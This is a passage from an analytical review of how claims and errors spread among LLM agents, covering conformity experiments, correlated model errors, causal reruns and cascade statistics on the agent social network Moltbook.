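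The threshold of 3 would not by itself rule out an independent cascade, since a 0.21 chance of adoption per endorser also gives a probability of about one half after three endorsers. The S shape favours a threshold model, but two features of the experiment make that shape more likely. The standard personality included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which is close to a threshold rule. The formula that converts the two scores into a probability also produces an S whenever the difference between them rises steadily with the number of endorsers.

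Other experiments also found S-shaped responses. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini changed when a minority did. Both results are consistent with a fractional threshold, but the threshold varies greatly between models.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also placed 30 agents on networks with the same average number of contacts but different amounts of clustering. For claims near the tipping point, the average cascade reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 83% and 65%, and with forecasts of commuting times they were 62% and 48%. This matches Centola and Macy's prediction that complex contagions spread more widely on clustered networks. Close to the tipping point, the same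 claim under the same conditions sometimes reached almost all the agents and sometimes very few.

These simulations assume that an agent's response depends only on the fraction of its neighbours who believe the claim. If two of an agent's four neighbours believed it, the prompt stated that five of its ten peers did. Baumann and Starnini found that this substitution changes how mistral:7b responds, so the simulated cascade sizes may be wrong. The comparison between clustered and random networks is more reliable, because both had the same average number of contacts.

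### An independent cascade rule fitted to errors

The main evidence for the independent cascade model comes from teams of agents working on a task. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single false claim spread from one agent's output into the work of others. They counted an agent as an adopter if it stated or relied on the claim, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it. In the rule they fitted, each contact that holds the claim has a separate chance β of passing it on in each round, and agents lose the claim at a rate δ. Because contacts get a new chance every round, the rule is closer to the repeated version that Goldenberg and colleagues used than to the original, which gives each contact only one chance.

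The fitted rule followed the average growth of the error closely. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error that Xie and colleagues report:

| Arrangement of the team | Fitted β | Typical error, percentage points | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 2.8 | 92% |
| Layered, with links within layers | 0.85 | 6.7 | 82% |
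| Decentralised | 0.37 | 4.0 | 98% |

The fitted δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had it.

A good fit to these curves is only weak evidence that exposures act independently. The independent rule has two adjustable values, and most of the curves rise quickly to nearly 100%, as they would under a low threshold. Xie and colleagues did not fit a threshold rule for comparison. They fitted a second version of the independent rule, which adds up the contacts' influence in an exponential formula, and it fit the layered teams less well. But they capped β at 1, where a single contact in this version succeeds with a probability of only 0.63, and the cap alone could explain the worse fit.

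The fitted β also varies across arrangements, from 0.37 to 0.92, which suggests that it reflects more than how persuasive the error was to these agents. It was lowest in the decentralised teams, where agents hear from many others, as expected if each contact matters less when an agent has more of them.

Another experiment allows a rough check of independence itself. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open-weight models questions that they had already answered correctly, this time adding that one peer, or four, had given a particular wrong answer. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science), and a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. If each of four peers had the same separate chance as a single peer, the models would have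 switched to the wrong answer far more often than they did:

| Questions | Switched after one peer | Four peers, if independent | Four peers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% |
| GPQA | 36.5% | 83.7% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA | 42.5% | 89.1% | 71.0% |

Answers that stayed the same when one peer was wrong were also less likely than expected to switch when four were. On MMLU, 14.7% of them switched, whereas 30% would have switched if each of the three additional peers had an independent chance of changing the answer. Resisting one peer therefore predicts resistance to more, contrary to the independent cascade model. This need not mean that any individual agent follows a threshold. The figures combine many models and questions, and each model was set to give its most likely answer. A mixture of answers that switch easily and answers that hardly ever switch would produce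 the same shortfall.

### Larger groups

Two lines of experiments give apparently opposite results about group size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked agents to choose between two options with no reason to prefer either, after reading the current choice of every other agent. In groups of 50, nine of the ten models they plotted followed an S-shaped curve. If a fraction x of the group favours an option, an agent chooses it with probability

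½ [1 + tanh(c(2x − 1))],

where c measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When 60% favour an option, an agent with c = 1 chooses it 60% of the time and an agent with c = 3.75 chooses it 82% of the time.

For most models, c fell as the group grew. Full agreement became practically unattainable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These curves resemble a soft fractional threshold, but again the fraction alone does not determine the response. A larger group made the curve less steep, whereas extra contacts moved the midpoint in the sharing experiment.

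In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that larger groups became more predictable. Agents met in random pairs, and each tried to say the same word as its partner, remembering only its last five meetings. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, groups settled on the same one of the two words in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Some groups settled on a word that individual agents had initially disfavoured. The outcome became certain above some group size, between 2 and about 10,000 depending on the model and pair of words, except in a few cases where large groups never agreed.

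Neither classical model describes this game well, because agents can change their minds repeatedly. But the game does offer an explanation for unanimity that doesn't require an instruction. A slight bias, amplified by the agents' exchanges, can lead hundreds of them to settle on the same arbitrary phrase every time, which an observer might attribute to an instruction.

The results probably differ because the agents could see different things. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent the whole group, while Flint and colleagues showed each agent one partner at a time. A shared channel is more like the first setup, unless each agent reads only a few recent posts.

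In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same word-matching agents on networks of up to 100,000. With only four contacts per agent, groups took up to 12 times as long to agree as when any agent could meet any other. QwQ-32B agents with 16 contacts each took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair of words. Llama 3.1 70B agents were an exception, agreeing sooner on the sparse networks for some pairs of words. The time a group takes to agree may therefore depend as much on who can talk to whom as on how persuasive a message is.

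### Consensus that outlasts the pressure

Standard cascade models assume that adoption is permanent. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this by measuring a second curve, the probability that an agent keeps a belief when a given number of its peers share it. They then added agents that never gave up the belief, increased their number until the whole group had adopted it, and gradually removed them. The rest of the group still held the belief after all of these agents were gone. The difference between adoption levels as the agents were added and as they were removed was largest for the least plausible claims, which were hard to establish but just as persistent afterwards.

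An observer who finds a false claim throughout a channel therefore cannot conclude that anyone is still promoting it. The duration of the cascade may not help, because agents can keep relying on a claim long after they stop posting about it.

Passaro and colleagues measured persistence differently, as the share of agents that had to insist on another word before the group abandoned an established one. On a network with hubs, the median share was 3% when these agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they occupied random positions and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. When every agent could meet every other, position made no difference, and GPT-4o groups needed a median of 10% to abandon the word they tended to avoid and 17% to abandon the one they preferred.

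Llama groups that began with every agent using "her" or "short" abandoned the word even without committed opponents. But in 27 combinations of model, words, network and position, overturning the agreement required at least 95% of agents to insist on the alternative. Persistence therefore depends on the model and the message, and the lasting consensus among Banerjee and Moghaddas's 30 agents may not be typical.

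Xie and colleagues also say that agent teams become more resistant to correction as work proceeds. Their evidence is that the number of rounds an error had affected before someone intervened rose from 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. This shows that later corrections have more work to undo, but not that agents had become less willing to accept them.

### What the prompts leave out

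In most of these experiments, the prompt gives the number of adopters. An agent in a real channel has to work it out by reading the posts, recognising different wordings of the same claim and noticing whether two posts come from the same author. An agent might respond strongly to "12 of 152" in a prompt but miss twelve endorsements scattered through a long log.

Real messages also contain reasons, which a count of peers leaves out. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed each of seven open-weight models the answer and explanation of a single peer that disagreed with it about how to classify a text. On a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for the largest possible shift towards the peer's answer, most pairings of the larger models scored above 0.5. One message with an explanation can therefore be enough to sway an agent, as in a simple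 contagion, even if the agent ignores a bare report that one peer disagrees. Hussain and Nielbo found that reasons had a smaller effect. Four peers that gave a one-line reason changed 24.9% of correct MMLU answers, compared with 22.8% when they only stated their answer and 18.6% when they stressed how certain they were.

The social setting can also change the curve. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on questions such as whether to display a banana or an apple, with 120 repetitions for each number of peers. GPT-5.1 hardly responded when the prompt made its vote public, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity also depends on the majority's group identity and credentials. A curve from an anonymous poll may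 therefore not apply to a workplace channel where agents have names and roles.

Some of the measured effect may not be social. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in peer-pressure tests does not require a speaker. If a claim has the same effect when it appears in the prompt without a speaker, the experiment has measured suggestibility to text. Such a claim could still spread through a channel, but the number of distinct adopters would be the wrong measure of exposure. Experimenters can check for this by presenting the claim with no source and measuring how much of the effect remains.

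The yes-or-no format and the lack of memory are further simplifications. Real agents can ask for evidence, repeat a claim with doubts or stay silent, and an agent that remembers refusing may refuse again to stay consistent. Flint and colleagues show that researchers can measure agents with memory, but the number of measurements grows quickly. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in 1,365 different states, and each must be measured separately.

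The complete curves come from small or older models. The voting experiment included GPT-5.1, and Niu and colleagues tested grok-4.3, both of which are more recent. Niu and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of instruction following because the prompts rated each source's reliability. It does not show how grok-4.3 would respond to a claim from an unrated source.

Extrapolating from older models is risky because capability seems to have different effects in different tasks. De Marzo and colleagues found that the more capable models they tested followed the majority more strongly when neither option was better. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models that knew more about a subject were less likely to abandon a correct answer, while size made no difference between 2.4 and 70 billion active parameters. A frontier model might therefore reject a false claim that it can check but still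 follow the majority on an arbitrary choice.

Operators can instead measure how often their own agents adopt a message. In the eight-agent server room, an agent can see between one and seven adopters, so testing each case 200 times would take 1,400 model calls per message. The prompts could include real posts from the channel rather than state the number of adopters.

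## Why copies of the same model do not adopt independently

To predict how many agents in a channel will adopt a message, an observer has to know each agent's adoption curve and how the agents' decisions are related. Both standard models treat agents as largely independent, which is doubtful when the agents run on the same model, follow the same prompt and read the same documents.

### Three kinds of independence

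The models rely on three different assumptions:

| Assumption | Independent cascade model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate exposures: refusing at one exposure does not change an agent's chance of adopting at the next | Needed | Not needed, because the influence of adopters accumulates |
| Separate decisions: once an observer knows what every agent has seen, one agent's choice says nothing more about another's | Needed, because every attempt has its own coin flip | Needed if agents draw their thresholds at random |
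| Separate deciders: each account makes its own decision | Needed to count reach | Needed to count reach and to tell when enough others have adopted |

An agent's exposures to a claim are not independent if the agent sticks to an earlier refusal or if the posts it sees repeat one another. Five copies of a model are likely to repeat one another when they give their reasons for a claim.

Copies of a model can still decide independently, for example when a message has a 10% chance of persuading each copy and each samples its answer at random. But an observer rarely knows how persuasive a message is, and one that persuades one copy is likely to persuade others. If the software always picks the model's most likely answer, nearly all copies with the same prompt will make the same choice. Shared prompts and documents can also lead different models to the same decision, because an error in the text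 reaches all of them.

If one program posts under 20 names, those accounts do not decide independently. In a channel where agents wait for 20 adopters, that program could trigger adoption by everyone else. Shared memory can have a similar effect. If one agent saves a conclusion in a common store and five others post it without checking, six accounts make a claim that only one of them has worked out.

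Shared schedules mainly affect what agents see. Two agents on the same timer read the same window of recent posts, so they either both see a message or both miss it. Their adoptions tend to coincide even if they decide separately.

### One hundred agents

Suppose two channels each have 100 agents, and each agent adopts a message with probability 0.1. In the first channel, the agents decide independently. In the second, they form ten groups of ten, and the members of each group always make the same choice because they share a model, a prompt and a source. No agent in either channel influences another.

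| | Independent agents | Ten groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of adopters | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 9.5 |
| Chance of 18 or more adopters | 1% | 26% |
| Chance of 30 or more adopters | 2.4 in 100 million | 7 in 100 |

In the grouped channel, 30 agents adopt whenever three groups do. If the channel carries 100 such messages a day, about seven will reach 30 or more adopters. If agents adopted independently, this would happen about once in 1,100 years, so a test that assumes independence would report coordination every day when the agents are only responding alike.

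This can happen even if the agents are not identical. Suppose nine messages in ten persuade each agent with probability 0.07, and the tenth with probability 0.37. The average is still 0.1, and the agents decide separately about each message, but about 9 messages in 100 are adopted by 30 or more agents. An observer who estimated a single probability from past traffic would again raise false alarms.

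Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to express such dependence as an effective number of independent decisions. For k agents whose choices have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

In the grouped channel, each agent's choices correlate perfectly with those of 9 of the other 99 agents and not at all with the rest. The average correlation is only 0.09, but it makes the 100 agents equivalent to 10 independent ones. The formula gives how much the number of adopters varies, but not the exact chance of an extreme result. For example, the channel with one unusually persuasive message in ten has almost the same correlation but a slightly higher chance of 30 adopters.

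### How alike models answer

Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had judged the same pairs, and Kohli counted any departure from their majority answer as an error. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. At the same correlation, 100 agents would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

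Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly higher than the roughly 0.39 for other pairs. Rewording the prompt and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. An operator therefore cannot count on varied prompts to make agents independent.

People's answers are not fully independent either. On this and two similar tasks, ten human answers drawn at random were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. A test that assumes independence would also raise false alarms in a human group, though probably fewer.

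Larger comparisons also found shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

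Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, however. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models favour options in certain positions, which makes them agree more than one time in three even without a shared misconception. It uses a stricter null model that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. Errors still appeared to be partly shared between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but the evidence is thin, since one comparison used only 12 questions. For a channel, the distinction between shared misconceptions and shared position preferences may not matter much, because a shared preference for the first option also makes agents respond alike.

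Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two agents that adopt a message with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

chance that both adopt = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to read 15 open-weight models' judgements from their internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. If two agents each adopt with probability 0.1, those correlations give a 4.2% and a 3.3% chance that both do, compared with 1% if they adopt independently. In the experiment, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, only slightly more than the 8.9% for pairs from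 different families.

Models also resemble one another in open-ended writing, which matters for detectors that look for similar posts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each and compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

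Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question resemble one another simply because they address the same subject. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. A detector that treated a similarity of 0.8 as evidence of copying would therefore flag many posts that agents had written separately, including some that make different points.

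These figures describe answers to questions, and most of them concern errors. Agents' decisions to adopt a message in a channel could be more or less correlated than that, so an operator would have to measure the correlation with the actual agents and messages.

### Shared documents

Agents often retrieve documents before they act, and retrieving the same ones can align their actions even if they never communicate. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song tested trading agents on past cryptocurrency prices. All the agents had the same prices and risk limits, and Song varied only the share of retrieved documents they had in common. As that share rose from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By Kohli's formula, 100 such agents would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones with no documents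 in common and 2.4 with all of them in common. The correlation of only 0.04 with no shared documents suggests that identical prices alone did little to align the agents.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found correlated trading in seven models that responded separately to 64 market scenarios. They first subtracted each model's reaction to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average over N models has variance

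(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, no number of models could bring the variance below 0.010, about half that of a single model.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain these results are.

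Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which every agent read the same eight comments each round. When the comments were neutral, every order moved the price towards the true value. When all eight claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the share of orders that did so fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. With only language model traders in the market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. An observer might have suspected the traders of a coordinated attack, although they had sent one another no messages.

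*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with copies of the same model not adopting independently, because agents that rely on their own information will still act alike when they have the same information.

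### Influence, similarity and outside causes

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) described the same difficulty in social science and called it the reflection problem. It arises when a researcher sees that members of a group behave alike and wants to know whether the group's behaviour influences its members. Manski has compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell which one caused the other to move, or whether both were responding to something else.

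A simple version of Manski's model shows why more data may not help. Let s be the share of agents that would adopt a claim because of a common source alone, and let β measure how strongly each agent responds to the share a that adopts. Then

a = s + βa, which gives a = s/(1 − β).

If 40% of the agents adopt, the source may have persuaded all of them, with no influence among the agents (β = 0). It may also have persuaded only 20%, with influence doubling the number (β = 0.5), or 10%, with influence quadrupling it (β = 0.75). In a 1991 working paper, Manski proves that β cannot be recovered in a linear model of this kind if all members of a group share the traits that affect their behaviour. A channel of copies with one prompt and one source meets that condition. β is more likely to be recoverable if those traits vary within groups and also differ somewhat between them, so an operator could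 learn more from several channels with different mixtures of agents.

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) measured how much similarity among people can be mistaken for influence. It followed the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service, among 27.4 million users of an instant messaging network. Users with at least one friend who had adopted were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users. They were only about three times as likely to adopt as users who had no such friend but were equally likely to have one, judging by 46 personal and network characteristics. Similarity explained just over half of the adoptions among users whose friends had adopted, and influence explained at most 49.8%.

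Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were random, but similarity explained much of this clustering too. Similarity also distorted the adoption curve. In the comparison with random users, each additional adopting friend seemed to have more influence than the last, which would suggest a threshold. After matching, each additional friend had the same effect as the last or a smaller one, because users with many adopting friends were especially similar to them. An observer who plotted a curve from channel logs could likewise mistake the effect of shared traits for a threshold.

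Matching adjusts only for traits that researchers have recorded. Shalizi and Thomas note that unrecorded similarities may still account for part of the influence that Aral and colleagues estimated. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes this problem from shared surroundings, which can affect connected people even if they had nothing in common when they met. Both problems usually arise with agents in a channel because an operator deploys similar agents together and gives them the same sources, not because the agents choose similar contacts, as friends do.

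### What a rerun can settle

Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually cannot make one person act to see whether a friend does the same, let alone do so repeatedly. An operator can restore what an agent had read, delete one message and ask the agent to decide again, as many times as necessary. Because the model, prompt and documents stay the same, hidden similarity cannot explain a change in how often the agent adopts. If it adopts just as often without the message, the operator can restore the message and delete a suspected common source instead.

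*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) shows how removing one possible cause can overturn an apparent case of influence. Liu simulated groups of three or five agents and measured how far their outputs departed from an even spread over ten categories. A score of 1 matched the departure in a group of isolated agents working with text. Groups that shared information about images averaged 1.40, as if the agents were amplifying one another. When Liu switched off the only part of the simulator that treated images differently from text, the average fell to 0.87. Isolated agents had also scored about 1.5 with that part switched on, so communication was not responsible for the high scores.

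Liu's runs with real models are harder to interpret. Groups with identical instructions scored about 1.0 on text, but the agents did not read one another's messages. Instead, the software moved each agent's output probabilities 30% of the way towards the group average, which changes little if the agents are already alike. A group using GPT-4o-mini scored 1.72 on images, but the baseline was isolated agents working with text, so the images alone might explain the difference.

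Randomness is one of several obstacles that remain even with reruns. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays social-deduction games with altered wording, using a hosted model that can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The paper therefore also replays each game unaltered and uses those runs as the comparison.

Restoring everything the agent saw can also be difficult. *ReplayRCA* (2026) requires every recorded observation to reappear byte for byte before the experimenter changes anything, which is possible because its test environment is deterministic. In a live channel, a web page the agent read may have changed since, or the provider may have withdrawn the agent's model.

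A deeper problem is that when messages are redundant, each one appears to have almost no effect, even if together they caused nearly all the adoptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with p = 0.05, an agent in the second step had read about 50 adopters' posts and had a 92.3% chance of adopting. Deleting one post would lower this to 91.9%, and an operator would need about 70,000 reruns of each version to detect the difference reliably. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) therefore tests removing groups of messages as well as single ones, but 50 messages have more than a quadrillion possible subsets, too many to test them all. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples individual steps of an agent's run and uses Shapley values to estimate how the steps interact. Shapley values divide credit among the steps by averaging each step's effect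 over different combinations of the others.

If the operator removes the first post but keeps the replies, the agent can still read the claim in them. The operator can instead regenerate everything that followed, but the new posts will differ partly by chance, so the operator has to run the whole exchange several times.

Finally, as with the private stores that Abrahamsson and colleagues used, a rerun can show influence without revealing whether somebody ordered it. If an operator has told 20 agents to endorse whatever one account posts, deleting that account's post would stop the endorsements, just as it would if the agents had found the post convincing.

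## Cascades on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is the largest public record of agents writing posts that other agents can read. The site opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on posts or other comments, and vote, while people watch. An agent can read every post, but it usually sees only those in its feed when it checks in.

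De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents up to 6 October 2026 for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. Meta agreed to buy the site in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Each day in early October, Moltbook still received about 10,000 posts but only a few tens of new agents.

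### How agents read and post

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program installed on the owner's computer that wakes the agent on a timer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that at each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Agents at first checked in about every four hours, but Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. Li (2026) notes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that an agent can also answer immediately when another agent mentions it, which may help explain the reply delays of a few seconds that Eziz found.

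Since all the agents fetch the same checklist, a single edit can change behaviour across the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. When Moltbook capped new agents' activity on 8 February, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a new checklist included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. These comparisons have no control group, and the site was changing quickly in other ways. Still, an observer who didn't know about the checklist might have thought that thousands of agents had agreed to post less, when a common response to one file would explain the drop.

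Nobody knows how many of the posts were dictated by people. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the public and traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 owners. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that all but eight of the 106,916 linked X accounts controlled a single agent. But 98.8% of those accounts still had the default profile picture, and one person can open many accounts, so this doesn't rule out owners with many agents.

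### Wide threads with few replies

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first 3.5 days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Comments were 1.07 steps below the post on average and five at most, and 93.5% of them received no reply. The average post drew 7.7 direct comments, while the average comment drew 0.07 replies. If these threads are treated as a branching process, R is 0.07 after the first step, so almost every chain of replies stops there.

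Later studies covered longer periods and different sets of threads:

| | Holtz | Zerhoudi and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | First 3.5 days | First 40 days | First eight months |
| Threads measured | All | At least one comment | 25 to 99 comments |
| Depth | Average comment at 1.07 steps | 85.6% of threads have a depth of 1 | Median depth of 3; 13.2% of threads have a depth of 1 |
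| Median time to first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds | Not reported |

The share of threads with a depth of 1 differs mainly because of thread size. The median thread in the 40-day data had two commenters, and a thread with one comment cannot be deeper than 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues also retrieved only some of the nested comments, which would make threads look flatter than they were.

Larger threads are much wider than smaller ones but only slightly deeper. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, depth grows roughly as n^0.1 and maximum breadth as n^1.1, where n is the number of comments. A thread with four times as many comments is about 15% deeper and 4.6 times as wide. In a branching process where each comment gets one reply on average (R = 1), depth and breadth would both double.

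Sustained exchanges between two agents also seem rare, though estimates depend on what counts as an answer. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1% of links between agents ran both ways, but it counted only comments on posts. Holtz, who also counted replies to comments, found 20%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, but the deepest thread they found reached 47 steps.

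Most threads go quiet within hours, while a few last for days. De Marzo and colleagues found this pattern in seven monthly samples from February to August. For each half hour, they divided a thread's new comments by its existing ones to get a growth rate. The rate was about 17 times lower for threads ten times as old. Many agents are active for even less time than the threads. Price and colleagues found that, in the first 12 days, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes.

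Activity also clusters by time of day. Price and colleagues found that 54.8% of posts fell in the six busiest hours, compared with 25% if posts were evenly spread. Shared timers, or owners in the same time zones, could explain this.

A post's popularity depends on whether it is measured in comments or upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that a discussion with twice as many comments has about twice as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about 1.7 times as many on Moltbook. Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts in their sample received 97% of upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that for the first month the checklist had no step telling agents to vote. Few votes on a post with hundreds of comments may therefore reflect the checklist more than the agents' opinion of the post.

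### Copied messages and shared phrases

In Holtz's data, 34.1% of the messages were exact duplicates. One began "we are drowning in text" and appeared 2,623 times, and several others promoted cryptocurrencies. Holtz reports that the seven most frequent messages make up 16.1% of the total, but the counts listed for them add up to only 7.5%.

Two agents are unlikely to write the same long message by chance, so exact copies probably have a common origin. They could come from a single account posting repeatedly, several owners using one script, or agents copying what they read, and only the last would be a cascade. Holtz counts copies of each message but not the accounts that posted them, so the figures do not measure reach.

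In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) searched three weeks of data from 90,704 agents for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated all posts containing a given phrase as one cascade, with the earliest post as its source. This produced 10,323 cascades and about 8.6 million adoptions, or 95 per agent.

Many of these cascades may consist of common vocabulary. Yee and Koh write that a minimum of two words avoids matches on common function words, but it still allows phrases such as "of the". The data contain about 2.7 million interactions, so a phrase that appears in one message in 1,000 would form a cascade of some 2,700 messages even if no agent had read another's post. Agents can also take phrases, including longer ones, from a shared source. The words "my human" appear in 9.4% of the messages Holtz collected,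 and Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

Yee and Koh found that the sizes of cascades of at least 104 messages follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57. About a third of the cascades that reach a given size in this range also reach twice that size. The exponent does not show whether agents influenced one another, because a cascade's size here is the number of messages that contain the phrase. If somebody shuffled the dates of all the messages, so that no post could have influenced a later one, every cascade would keep its size and the exponent would not change. Power laws are also not specific to contagion, since branching processes near R = 1 produce one with an exponent of 1.5, but word frequencies follow them too, including in Holtz's Moltbook data.

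### Two opposite estimates of the effect of exposure

Yee and Koh also estimated how exposure to a phrase affects its adoption. Their first model is a logistic regression, which gives the probability p of adoption after x exposures:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x².

The probability peaks where x = 0.328/(2 × 0.0074), or about 22 exposures. Their second is a survival model, which estimates how quickly agents that have not yet adopted do so. In that model, each additional exposure lowers the rate of adoption by 47%. The two give very different predictions:

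| Exposures | Probability of adoption, logistic model | Rate of adoption relative to no exposures, survival model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 53% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 22 | 22% | Less than 0.0001% |

Yee and Koh describe both results as saturation, in which each further exposure has less effect. Yet the logistic curve steepens at first, adding 2.4 percentage points over the first five exposures and 5.6 over the next five, which is closer to the S shape of a threshold model. The fall after 22 exposures may come from the equation, because a curve with a negative squared term has to turn down eventually.

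The models measure different things, which could explain a small part of the conflict. An agent's total chance of having adopted can keep rising while its rate of adoption falls. But if exposures arrive at even intervals, and each one cuts an otherwise constant rate by 47%, the total chance can never be much more than twice what it was before the first exposure, whereas in the logistic model it rises almost thirtyfold.

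Differences between agents are a more promising explanation. More active agents read and write more posts, so they have more exposures and more opportunities to use a phrase. The logistic curve would then rise even without influence. In the survival model, the agents most inclined to use a phrase do so early and leave the comparison. Those that remain after many exposures are mostly agents that seldom use it, so the rate falls even if exposure never makes any agent less likely to use the phrase.

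The two models also seem to use data arranged in different ways. The survival model covers a random sample of 100 cascades, with 123,590 adoptions in 286,125 observations (43%), whereas the logistic model never predicts a probability above 22%. Yee and Koh don't define an exposure precisely enough to show whether both models count exposures the same way.

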